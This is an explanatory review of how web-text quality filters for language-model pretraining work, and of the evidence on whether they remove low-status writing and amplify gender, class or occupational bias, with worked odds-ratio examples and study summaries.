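# Whether filtering low-status text out of pretraining data amplifies demographic bias in language models

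## How web text is filtered before a language model is trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that developers collect from the web. Developers discard most of this text using automatic filters meant to remove spam, gibberish and poor writing. Some researchers argue that these filters also remove pages by or about people of low social standing more often than other pages, and that training on what remains makes models more biased about gender, race and class. The filters work in quite different ways, so judging this argument requires some knowledge of them.

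### The stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens, and the training procedure adjusts it after each batch to improve its predictions. The resulting base model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, usually through instruction tuning on examples of requests and good answers, then preference training on judgments about which of two answers is better, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some test.

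Pretraining is by far the largest stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens of text, followed by a "midtraining" stage on only 100 billion tokens of selected material. Building the base model took more than 90% of the project's computing.

Most of the web text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at about 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that such crawls favor wikis, news sites and blogs and lean heavily towards English. Writing from some groups is therefore scarce in the data before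 any filter runs.

### One page in the pipeline

Suppose a hotel housekeeper posts 300 words on a work forum about how to turn over a room in twenty minutes, and eight colleagues reply. Common Crawl saves the page. Developers process such pages differently from there, but the order of steps in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) is typical.

The pipeline first checks the page's address against a blocklist of unwanted sites. It then extracts the text and drops the menus and buttons. A language classifier scores how likely the text is to be English. Many pipelines require a score of at least 0.65, so slang and misspelling can reduce a page's chance of passing. The pipeline then applies rules about the form of the text, followed by deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies. In many recent pipelines, a quality classifier then scores the remaining pages, and the developer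 keeps only those above some cutoff.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents each of these steps for FineWeb, an open corpus drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The address, language and basic shape filters left 36 trillion tokens. Deduplication cut that to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion. One of these rules removes any page on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. It could remove a forum thread full of one-line replies, no matter how good the original post was.

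### Rules about length, repetition and common words

The most widely copied rules come from Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a page stays only if it meets all of these conditions, among others:

- it has between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters;
- at least 80% of its words contain a letter;
- it has no more than one hash sign or one ellipsis for every ten words;
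- no more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, and no more than 30% end in an ellipsis;
- it contains at least two of the words *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with*.

A second set of limits removes repetitive pages, such as those in which more than 30% of lines are duplicates or the most frequent two-word phrase accounts for more than 20% of the characters.

These rules are appealing because they don't depend on what a page is about, but they are based on the assumption that good text looks like ordinary prose. Reflection, an AI company, tested this assumption on technical pages it had already judged worth keeping. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gopher's rules at their usual settings would have removed 80 to 88% of that text. Reflection now separates mathematics, code and science pages first and applies different rules to each.

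### Classifiers that compare a page with good examples

A reference classifier scores text by how closely it resembles a chosen set of reference texts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. OpenAI trained a simple statistical classifier on two sets of text. The "good" set contained Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. The other set was raw Common Crawl. The classifier learned which words distinguish the two sets, then gave every page in the crawl a score *s* between 0 and 1.

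OpenAI used a random cutoff for each page. Its program drew a number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − *s*, where *s* is the page's score. The probability of keeping a page is therefore (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, less than 3% for 0.5, and 1 in 512 for 0. A little unusual text therefore gets through. *The Pile* (2021), a paper on an open corpus, reports that OpenAI's setting, applied with a similar classifier, would keep 6% of the crawl text collected for that corpus. The corpus was built with a looser setting that kept 24%.

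The housekeeper's post scores higher the more its vocabulary resembles that of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The procedure does not measure whether a page is accurate or clear. Gopher's developers refused to use such a classifier because they thought it "could inadvertently bias towards a certain demographic" or erase some dialects.

CCNet, a pipeline Facebook researchers published in 2019, gets at resemblance another way. It trains a small language model on Wikipedia alone and measures how badly that model predicts each new page. The measure is perplexity:

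perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | the four preceding words) )

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the Wikipedia model gave to the word that came next. Low perplexity means the text reads like Wikipedia, and CCNet's users drop text whose perplexity is above a chosen level. Ziems and colleagues observe that the remaining text is mostly standard American English, written in the third person and in a neutral, semi-formal register. A post that begins "I always strip the bed first" is therefore more likely to be dropped. The measure also has a technical flaw. The Gopher team pointed out that repetitive text can score well even when it is worthless, because it is easy to predict.

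### Classifiers trained on another model's ratings

Newer filters rely on a language model's ratings instead of a set of good examples. FineWeb-Edu, the best-documented case, is a subset of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted the model to judge whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels" and to add points one at a time. A page earned the first point for giving some basic information on an educational topic, the third for being coherent and introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula", and the fifth for being perfectly suited to the classroom.

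Running a model of that size over all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the team trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, using 410,000 of the rated pages and holding back 50,000 to check it. The classifier scored 82% at identifying pages that deserved a 3 or higher, measured by F1, which combines how many good pages it finds with how many of its picks are right. The team then scored the whole corpus and kept the pages rated 3 or higher, which cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The method spread because models trained on the smaller set did markedly better on tests of school and exam knowledge.

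The housekeeper's post could be accurate, well organized and correctly spelled and still get a 1, because it teaches a job that no school curriculum covers. This matters for the bias argument because, unlike with a reference classifier, the page's topic can count against it directly, apart from the writer's style.

### Blocklists and toxicity filters

Two other filters target harmful text. A blocklist filter removes any page that contains a word on a set list. The best-known example was used for C4, a corpus Google built from a single 2019 crawl. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), C4 excluded every document that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", regardless of context. Albalak and colleagues relay a complaint that such lists remove legal and medical pages by mistake. A toxicity filter is a classifier that learns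 from comments people have labeled as abusive or not, then scores new text. Developers commonly use Perspective API, a scoring service from Google, or train their own small classifiers on labeled comments.

### How much goes, and what developers use now

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied standard filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured the share of tokens that remained. The English filter alone left 28.2%, and Gopher's repetition rules alone left 45.3%. A reproduction of the whole RefinedWeb recipe left 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which adds more deduplication and a quality classifier, left 2.1%.

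Such figures can mislead because much of the removed text is in other languages, duplicated, or machine-made junk, such as pages of search keywords, which has no bearing on anyone's social status. The more relevant figure for the bias argument is how much the quality filter removes from text that has already passed the rules and deduplication.

| Pipeline | Raw web data | After rules and deduplication | After quality selection |
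|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, then FineWeb-Edu | not reported | 15 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Olmo 3 | 252.6 billion pages | 9.7 billion pages | 3.15 billion pages |
| Beam, general English pages | 100.8 trillion tokens | 14.9 trillion tokens | 6.7 trillion tokens |

The last step removes 91% in the first row, about two-thirds in the second (where the developers also rebalanced topics) and 55% in the third. These are large cuts to text that was already presentable English, so a modest bias in the classifier could change whether much of it is kept.

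Open pipelines from 2025 and 2026 mostly share this design. *FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new pipeline, describes existing ones as "largely homogeneous", with general rules applied first and then a model-based classifier to filter out text that is clean but weak in content. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) still applies Gopher's rules near the start. Large companies also use classifiers. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held, who worked on the pretraining data for Llama 3 and Llama 4 at Meta, lists both among the models that rely on them.

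The newer designs define good text differently from GPT-3's, and they repeat text as well as remove it. *Olmo 3* trained its classifier to favor text resembling chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, so its ideal page is a helpful explanation rather than an encyclopedia entry. Reflection used a large language model with a handwritten prompt to label several hundred thousand pages, then trained its own small classifier on the labels. Olmo 3's pipeline also divides pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and sets how often each group appears in training. Beam keeps the top nine of its 20 tiers and includes the best of them about twice in training, so a page that passes the filter can still count half as much as another.

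"Quality" has no agreed meaning in web text filtering. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, and explicitly not as a property of the page itself. Reflection tested two popular classifiers on pages it had hand-picked as good or bad. DCLM's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's did so 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test set was small and deliberately difficult, and the classifiers might have scored higher on pages chosen by another company. Even so, a finding about whose text one filter removes may not hold for another filter.

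### What developers disclose

Most developers say little about how they filter web text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on English language models to find out how each developer kept harmful text out of its pretraining data. They sorted the methods into eight kinds, from selecting only trusted sources to toxicity classifiers and unspecified "safety policies". They found no mention of filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Amazon's Nova. (Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are other developers' base models with new post-training, so the omission is less informative for them.) Among the reports that did mention filtering, later ones tended to be vaguer. The report for Google's Gemma refers only to "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content".

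The survey was about filtering for harm, and a report could omit that and still describe quality filters at length. In practice, though, outsiders are in much the same position with both kinds of filter. They can test the filters of open projects such as FineWeb and Olmo, but they can only assume that most commercial models are filtered in a similar way.

### The argument in four claims

The worry that Gopher's developers raised in 2021 has since become a common view. Ziems and colleagues write that quality filters worsen racial and linguistic biases in pretraining data and favor outsiders' accounts of a group over its own members'. Their statement is about the data, and concluding from it that a chatbot will be biased requires four claims, each of which could be false even if the ones before it are true.

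1. Filters remove text unevenly. Pages by or about people in some occupations, classes, dialect communities and social groups have a lower chance of surviving than other pages.
2. The removal changes how the remaining text describes people. This does not follow automatically. A filter that dropped half of all pages about cleaners, whatever the cleaner's sex, would make cleaners rarer in the corpus but leave them as strongly associated with women as before.
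3. Models learn the change, so that a model trained on filtered text makes different assumptions about people from one trained on the same text unfiltered.
4. The difference survives post-training and shows up in what the finished assistant writes when a user leaves a person's gender, race, class or occupation open.

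## What counts as low-status text, bias and amplification

The four claims depend on words that researchers use in different senses. One study might find that a filter removes many pages written by cleaners, another that the remaining text mentions fewer women, and a third that a chatbot assumes a nurse is female. Each study could call its result "bias", but none of these findings implies the others.

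### Status, quality and offensiveness

Low-status text is text written by or about people whose occupation, class, dialect or social group has low social standing. The definition doesn't depend on quality, so it includes a well-written essay by a janitor and excludes a badly written essay by a surgeon about surgery.

Researchers measure writers' social status in several ways. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. They extracted the occupations that individual site owners gave for themselves, then looked up each occupation's estimated salary and its prestige, as rated by people in surveys. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues studied 910,000 articles from U.S. high school newspapers, using home values and education levels in each school's ZIP code. Such measures describe an occupation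 or a neighborhood, so they can be wrong about any one writer. They can also give different results. Clergy, for example, tend to rank higher in prestige than in salary.

Quality is harder to define, because a filter's scores often differ greatly from human readers' opinions. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and compared its scores with three human standards. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12). The essay question affected the scores much more. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored far higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to bring out personal experience. Among Pulitzer-winning books, the filter favored nonfiction and novels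 over poetry and plays. These results come from a copy of one old filter, but they are reason enough not to treat a low score as proof that a page is bad.

Blocklists and toxicity filters target offensive text, but they often react to words that merely look offensive. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl and asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. Automated systems flagged one sentence about how badly audiences of the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang aggressively about sex. The sentence comments on prejudice, and the students saw no reason to remove it. The 88.5% is only a rough guide, because there were two judges and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems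 disagreed.

### Text by a group and text about it

A text can be about a low-status worker, like a newspaper profile of a cleaner, or by one, like a cleaner's film review. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language (Technology) is Power* that research on "racial bias" mixes the two, because some papers study bias that a text expresses and others study bias against the people who wrote it.

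Most studies of filters can observe only one of these. Lucy and colleagues knew who wrote each page but left out race and gender, which people seldom state on such pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier instead counted mentions of named people, whose gender and origin they looked up in Wikidata, a public database. This method can show how a filter treats mentions of women well known enough to be in the database, but it reveals little about women in ordinary low-status jobs, such as cleaners, who rarely have an entry.

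A cleaner's blog about her work can be low-status text on every count and still be well written and inoffensive. Critics of filtering worry about the removal of pages like this. But a filter might remove the blog for reasons unrelated to her status. Gururangan and colleagues found that using "I", "we" or "you" in student opinion pieces lowered the filter's score by 5 percentage points, with topic and length held constant. Lucy and colleagues found that some quality classifiers act partly as topic filters and give low scores to sites about cleaning services. They also found that most filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages, which would give the blog some advantage over a cleaning company's website.

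A spam page about nurses is a different case. Suppose it repeats "best nurse agency, nurse jobs near you" two hundred times to attract search traffic. No nurse wrote it, and nursing ranks well above cleaning in most prestige surveys. Filtering out the page excludes no nurse's writing, but a study that counted removed pages mentioning nurses would record a loss. Even an entirely justified removal could also change how the corpus describes people. If the page calls every nurse "she", dropping it weakens the link between women and nursing in the remaining text, which can affect measured bias.

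Rap lyrics are the hardest of these to place. Many are in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Schools and employers have often looked down on AAL, so a lyric written in it counts as low-status text even if the rapper is rich. The lyric may contain words on a blocklist, its short lines and repeated chorus could break rules written for prose, and a classifier that scores poetry low may score it low too. These reasons for removing it have little to do with its quality. Removing a lyric that also demeans women would make both AAL and hostile text about women rarer in the corpus, which would be a loss on one measure of bias and a gain on another.

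### Under-representation and stereotyping

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what the harm was or who suffered it. Their survey separates allocational harms, in which a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, in which it portrays a group unfavorably, demeans it or ignores it. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The rest of the thirty typically measured representational harms such as stereotyping and imagined the effect on decisions such as résumé screening. An argument that filtering web pages leads to unfair hiring would have the same gap if it didn't measure the effect on hiring.

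The survey treats stereotyping and language that misrepresents each group's share of the population as separate representational harms. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite the survey for their definitions but classify under-representation as an allocational harm, so the labels vary even among people who use the same survey.

In the filtering argument, bias means a systematic difference in how a corpus or model presents social groups. It takes two forms. Under-representation means that a group appears less often than some stated standard, such as its share of the population, would require. Stereotyped association means that an attribute is linked to one group more than to another, as low-paid work might be to women. Correcting one form does not correct the other, since a corpus could mention very few women but show them all as surgeons, or mention women as often as men but show them all as cleaners.

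Under-representation and stereotyping also harm different people. A model trained on text that rarely mentions cleaners may contain little information about cleaning or cleaners' lives, which mostly affects cleaners and anyone asking about their work. If a model has learned to associate women with cleaning, that may affect every woman it writes about. The argument about default output involves both forms of bias. Default output is what a model writes about a person when the prompt doesn't specify gender, race, class or occupation. Under-representation could make cleaners rare in this output, and stereotyping could make the few who appear nearly all female.

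### How filtering changes an association

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages, each about one person with one job. Of the 500 pages about women, 300 are about low-status jobs and 200 are about high-status jobs. Of the 500 pages about men, 200 are about low-status jobs and 300 are about high-status jobs. A filter keeps 5% of the pages about low-status jobs and 15% of the pages about high-status jobs, regardless of the person's gender.

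| | Low-status jobs | High-status jobs | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, before filtering | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Men, before filtering | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Women, after filtering | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Men, after filtering | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The odds ratio is a common measure of association, here between gender and job status. Before filtering, the odds that a page about a woman shows her in a low-status job are 300 to 200, or 1.5. For men they are 200 to 300, or 0.67. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that gender and job status are unrelated.

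Write n₁₁ and n₁₂ for the number of pages about women in low-status and high-status jobs, and n₂₁ and n₂₂ for the same numbers for men. The odds ratio is then (n₁₁ × n₂₂)/(n₁₂ × n₂₁). Each kind of page has a retention rate r, the share of it that the filter keeps, and filtering multiplies each count by its rate. It follows that:

odds ratio after = odds ratio before × (r₁₁ × r₂₂)/(r₁₂ × r₂₁)

The same formula works when a developer repeats text, since a page that appears twice in training simply has a rate of 2.

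Epidemiologists have long used this result, because patients enter medical studies unevenly in much the same way. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, recount Joseph Berkson's classic demonstration that two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients because of who gets admitted. A filter could likewise create an association that the unfiltered web did not have. The formula is useful even when some rates are unknown. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, studied whether a type of inhaler affected deaths from COVID-19, but they had no full record of severe cases that never reached a hospital. They tried several assumptions about those patients, and an odds ratio of 1.07 became 1.28 under one assumption and 0.81 under another. An outsider could test a range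 of assumptions in the same way for a commercial filter whose details are secret.

In the example, the filter keeps 5% of pages about low-status jobs and 15% of pages about high-status ones. Because these rates are the same for women and men, the multiplier is (5 × 15)/(15 × 5) = 1, and the odds ratio linking women to low-status work stays at 2.25.

Other measures of the same 100 surviving pages do change, and they disagree about the direction:

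- Women's share of all pages falls from 50% to 45%, because more of their pages were about low-status jobs.
- Women's share within each class of job does not move. They still account for 60% of the low-status pages and 40% of the high-status ones.
- The share of women shown in low-status jobs drops from 60% to 33%, and the share of men from 40% to 18%. The gap between them narrows from 20 points to 15.
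- The ratio of those two shares rises from 1.5 to 1.83.

One could cite the last figure as evidence that the filter made stereotyping worse, or the narrower gap as evidence that it helped, and the arithmetic would be right either way. The ratio rises because the filter keeps 9% of all pages about women and 11% of all pages about men, and 1.5 × 11/9 is 1.83. In *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that selection of this kind leaves the odds ratio unchanged but can still shift a ratio of shares. The ratio also depends on which jobs one looks at. Men were 1.5 times as likely as women to appear in a high-status job before filtering, and only 1.23 times as likely afterward.

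Which measure matters depends on what a user asks the model. Suppose a model exactly reproduced the proportions in its training corpus. If a user asked for a story about someone in a low-status job, the model would make the character a woman 60% of the time, with or without the filter. If the user asked for a story about a woman, the model would give her a low-status job 33% of the time with the filter and 60% without it. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) measures these two directions separately for image classifiers. In one set of photographs, a model guessed "man" too often when a keyboard was present but guessed "keyboard" too rarely when a man was present. A single score for the link between men and keyboards hid this difference.

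Small changes to one retention rate can change the odds ratio substantially, and removing more pages about women can either raise or lower it. If the filter keeps 10% of pages about women in high-status jobs, instead of 15%, the odds ratio rises to 3.38. If it keeps 2.5% of pages about women in low-status jobs, instead of 5%, the odds ratio falls to 1.13 and the association nearly disappears.

| Share of pages the filter keeps | Women's share of all pages | Women shown in low-status jobs | Men shown in low-status jobs | Odds ratio |
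|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | 60% | 40% | 2.25 |
| 5% of low-status, 15% of high-status | 45% | 33% | 18% | 2.25 |
| As above, but 10% for women in high-status jobs | 39% | 43% | 18% | 3.38 |
| As above, but 2.5% for women in low-status jobs and 15% in high-status ones | 41% | 20% | 18% | 1.13 |
| Women 5% and 10%, men 10% and 15% | 35% | 43% | 31% | 1.69 |
| Women 10% and 20%, men 5% and 15% | 56% | 43% | 18% | 3.38 |

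The odds ratio stays the same when gender and job status affect retention independently, in the sense that their effects multiply. A filter that halved the chance of keeping any page about a woman, whatever her job, would meet this condition, but one that lowered that chance by 5 percentage points would not (fifth row of the table). The second filter lowers retention of high-status pages about women from 15% to 10%, which removes a third of the pages that would have been kept, and retention of low-status ones from 10% to 5%, which removes half. It therefore weakens the association between women and low-status work, even though it cuts women's share of the corpus to 35%.

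Jiang and Ding show that this holds generally. If a filter penalizes both pages about women and pages about low-status jobs, and the penalties add up, either directly or on the logistic scale that many classifiers use to combine evidence, the odds ratio cannot rise. If the filter instead favors pages about women while penalizing low-status jobs, the odds ratio cannot fall. In the last row, for example, women gain 5 points in each class of job and end up with 56% of the pages, but the association rises to 3.38, so a filter that favors women overall can make the corpus more stereotyped.

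Real filters may not follow any of these simple patterns, and a classifier might react to particular combinations, such as women in technical jobs. Still, the example shows that uneven removal alone does not determine whether bias grows. Answering that question requires all four retention rates. Removal rates by occupation alone or by gender alone are not enough, nor is a count of the pages a group lost.

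### Amplification compared with what?

Amplification is an increase in a measured bias relative to a stated baseline. In machine learning the baseline is usually the model's own training data, and Wang and Russakovsky use the term this way. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, notes that this avoids deciding what a fair result would be. But as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out, a model can score zero and still be heavily biased, because zero means only that the model is as biased as its data. A negative score means it is less biased than its data.

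That usual baseline is wrong for the filtering argument, because a model could match its filtered corpus exactly, and so amplify nothing in the usual sense, yet still be more biased than it would have been without the filter. Three other baselines are more relevant, each for a different question.

The claim that filtering changes how a corpus describes people uses the unfiltered web corpus as its baseline. Comparing the corpus before and after filtering isolates the filter's effect and doesn't require a model. The comparison can't show whether the original corpus was fair, and the web has its own gaps and stereotypes.

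The population is the natural baseline for anyone who wants a model to reflect the world, but it can give a very different answer from a comparison with training data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used prompts that didn't specify gender to have versions of Olmo 3 write about workers in 15 occupations. The model made more of the workers women than U.S. labor statistics would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs. The odds of a female character were 3.14 times as high after all post-training as in the base model. Yet in the examples used for instruction tuning, most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Whether the model is biased toward women, and by how much, therefore depends on the baseline. Labor statistics aren't a neutral target either, because they reflect any discrimination that affected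 who holds each job.

The baseline for testing whether models learn the change is a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. If the two models differ only in whether their data was filtered, most other sources of bias cancel out. However, unfiltered web text contains a lot of junk, and a model that writes badly may seem more or less biased for that reason alone. Comparing the filtered model with one trained on an equal amount of randomly chosen text would at least rule out differences in the quantity of data. Wang and Russakovsky observe that retraining a model from a different random start barely changes its accuracy but can change its measured fairness considerably, so a single pair of models is weak evidence.

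Even with a suitable baseline, comparing poorly matched data can make a model seem to amplify bias when it doesn't. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training pictures for 62 occupations. They measured bias as the distance from an even split between men and women. At first the generator seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 percentage points. But captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. They gave the gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics, while the researchers' prompts never mentioned gender. When the researchers compared the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions left gender out and resembled the prompts, the figure fell to 4.35 points. People who write web pages probably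 also mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "female surgeon", so comparing a corpus with a model's default output can lead to the same error.

A measure can also give the wrong result if it ignores how common each group is. Wang and Russakovsky studied a set of photographs with about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so an older measure classed ovens as a male object. But that share was low given how many men there were overall, so ovens were in fact associated with women. When the model exaggerated that association, the older measure showed a reduction in bias. In the same data, adjusting the model to predict "man" as often as men appeared cut the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Filters often change how common a group is, as with the fall from 50% to 45% in the worked example, so a measure with this flaw could show a change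 in stereotyping when only the number of women had changed.

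## Whether quality filters remove pages by people of lower occupational or social standing

The claim that filters remove text unevenly by occupation and class rests mainly on two studies. Lucy and colleagues grouped website owners by occupation, and Gururangan and colleagues grouped school newspapers by the neighborhoods around the schools. A 2026 review by Ziems and colleagues still cited these two studies on whose writing filters leave out. Both studies classify pages by who wrote them, not by whom they describe. They can show that a filter drops more pages by realtors than by reporters, but they can't show how this affects a language model, because neither study trained one on the text that the filters kept.

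### Website owners grouped by occupation

Lucy and colleagues took their websites from 24 Common Crawl snapshots covering 2020 to 2023. They used each site's "about" page to identify who ran it, then ran the filters on another page chosen at random from the same site. The filters therefore never scored the "about" page's description of the owner, such as "I am a realtor".

Organizations ran about 7.7 million of the sites, and individuals ran 2.6 million. To find the individuals' occupations, the researchers labeled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a small language model to recognize statements in which people name their own roles. The model found at least one role for about 2 million individuals. The analysis used the 780 roles that appeared at least 1,000 times. Some of these roles, such as "mommy", are not occupations.

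The team tested ten filters, of which four only identify English and six are quality filters. Three of the quality filters are copies of the classifiers used for GPT-3, the Pile and LLaMA. LLaMA is a 2023 model from Meta, and its classifier looked for pages like those Wikipedia cites. The other three quality filters are a classifier trained on Wikipedia alone, CCNet's perplexity measure and Gopher's rules.

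Developers set their cutoffs at different levels, so the researchers tried two for the filters that produce scores. One kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and the other dropped only the lowest-scoring 10%. Individuals' pages did better than organizations' pages on most filters, so it is fairer to compare each role's rate with the rate for all individuals.

| Quality filter | Kept when only the top 10% stay | All individuals | Removed when the bottom 10% go | All individuals |
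|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 copy | correspondent 38%, game developer 37%, historian 34% | 15% | home inspector 33%, realtor 24%, home stager 21% | 9% |
| The Pile copy | game developer 43%, data scientist 35%, correspondent 32% | 14% | home inspector 31%, realtor 26%, sales associate 23% | 10% |
| LLaMA copy | correspondent 32%, mayor 30%, historian 30% | 11% | quilter 25%, home inspector 24%, "mommy" 21% | 11% |
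| Wikipedia classifier | soprano 33%, conductor 32%, composer 31% | 12% | wedding planner 21%, dental assistant 20%, "mama" 19% | 8% |
| CCNet perplexity | law clerk 30%, litigator 26%, conductor 24% | 12% | jewelry designer 17%, fashion designer 15%, cinematographer 14% | 8% |

These differences are large. The copy of GPT-3's filter put home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth more than three times as often as the average individual's page. But the examples come from the extremes of a list of 780 roles, and they don't consistently match social standing. Realtors, home inspectors and especially cinematographers are not near the bottom in pay or prestige. Gopher's rules also removed many pages by people in visual trades, including 42% of jewelry designers' pages and 38% of illustrators', probably because they publish mostly pictures with little text.

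People in the lowest-status jobs hardly appear in the data. It contains roughly 1,100 websites by self-described cleaners and 1,200 by baristas, while the word "teacher" appears about 177,000 times. Neither cleaners nor baristas are among the ten roles that any of the five scoring filters removed most, and one of the language filters kept 95% of their pages, slightly more than average. Few people who clean for wages have a personal website, so the study mostly measures how filters treat people of modest standing who have one, often because they are selling a service.

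### Correlations with prestige and salary

To look beyond the extremes, Lucy and colleagues correlated prestige and salary separately with the average score that a filter gave to pages by people in each role. They had a prestige rating for 462 of the 780 roles and a salary for 497. The salaries came from O\*NET, the U.S. Labor Department's occupational database. For Gopher's rules, which produce no score, they used the share of pages kept.

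| Quality filter | Correlation with prestige | Correlation with salary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 copy | 0.22* | 0.11 |
| The Pile copy | 0.23* | 0.13 |
| LLaMA copy | 0.17* | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia classifier | 0.23* | 0.11 |
| CCNet perplexity | 0.22* | 0.21* |
| Gopher's rules | 0.11 | 0.21* |

\* Statistically significant after correction for 20 comparisons.

A correlation of 0.17 to 0.23 is weak. Prestige accounts for 3% to 5% of the variation in occupations' average scores. If scores and prestige both followed bell curves, the more prestigious of two randomly chosen occupations would have the higher score about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Prestige would be even worse at predicting whether a filter removes any single page, because averaging hides the differences among pages by people in the same occupation.

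Salary correlations were significant for only two filters, but all twelve correlations in the table are positive. With nearly 500 roles behind each one, even a correlation of 0.11 would pass the usual 5% test on its own. It fails here only because the researchers set a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. Errors in the data probably also pull the correlations toward zero. The salary and prestige ratings are American, while many of the websites are not, and an ambiguous title such as "researcher" got the average for every occupation it might refer to. My best reading is that all six quality filters have a small but real tilt toward higher-status occupations. The four language filters had no significant correlation with either measure.

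O\*NET doesn't list motherhood as an occupation, so the "mommy" and "mama" pages probably played no part in the correlations. The Wikipedia classifier put 18% of pages by self-described "mummies" in the bottom tenth, but a common language filter put 29% of them in the top tenth, compared with 17% for all individuals.

### School newspapers grouped by neighborhood

Gururangan and colleagues used student newspapers to study class. They expected newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban places to read more like professional news, and so to score higher. They found 2,483 schools whose newspaper sites used the same WordPress template, and narrowed the set to articles published from 2010 to 2019 by 1,410 U.S. high schools. They used their copy of GPT-3's classifier to estimate the probability that each article was "high quality".

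One of the articles, a profile of a graduating senior, scored 0.001. It included a favorite memory of English class and advice to younger students to stay awake and hand in their work. Another, a report on the football player Colin Kaepernick's advertising deal with Nike, scored 0.99.

The researchers averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and used regression to separate the influences on them. With the other factors held constant, each of these went with a rise of about 1 percentage point in the average score:

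- a 14-point rise in the share of the county's population living in urban areas;
- a 17-point rise in the share of local adults with a college degree;
- a doubling of local home values;
- a quadrupling of the number of students.

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The published coefficients predict an average score of about 0.22 for articles from a public school of 250 students in an entirely rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. For a public school of 2,000 students in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, they predict about 0.36. Under GPT-3's rule for keeping pages, an article that scored 0.36 would have a 1.2% chance of being kept, double the 0.6% chance for one that scored 0.22. Real articles vary widely around their school's average, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the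 effect.

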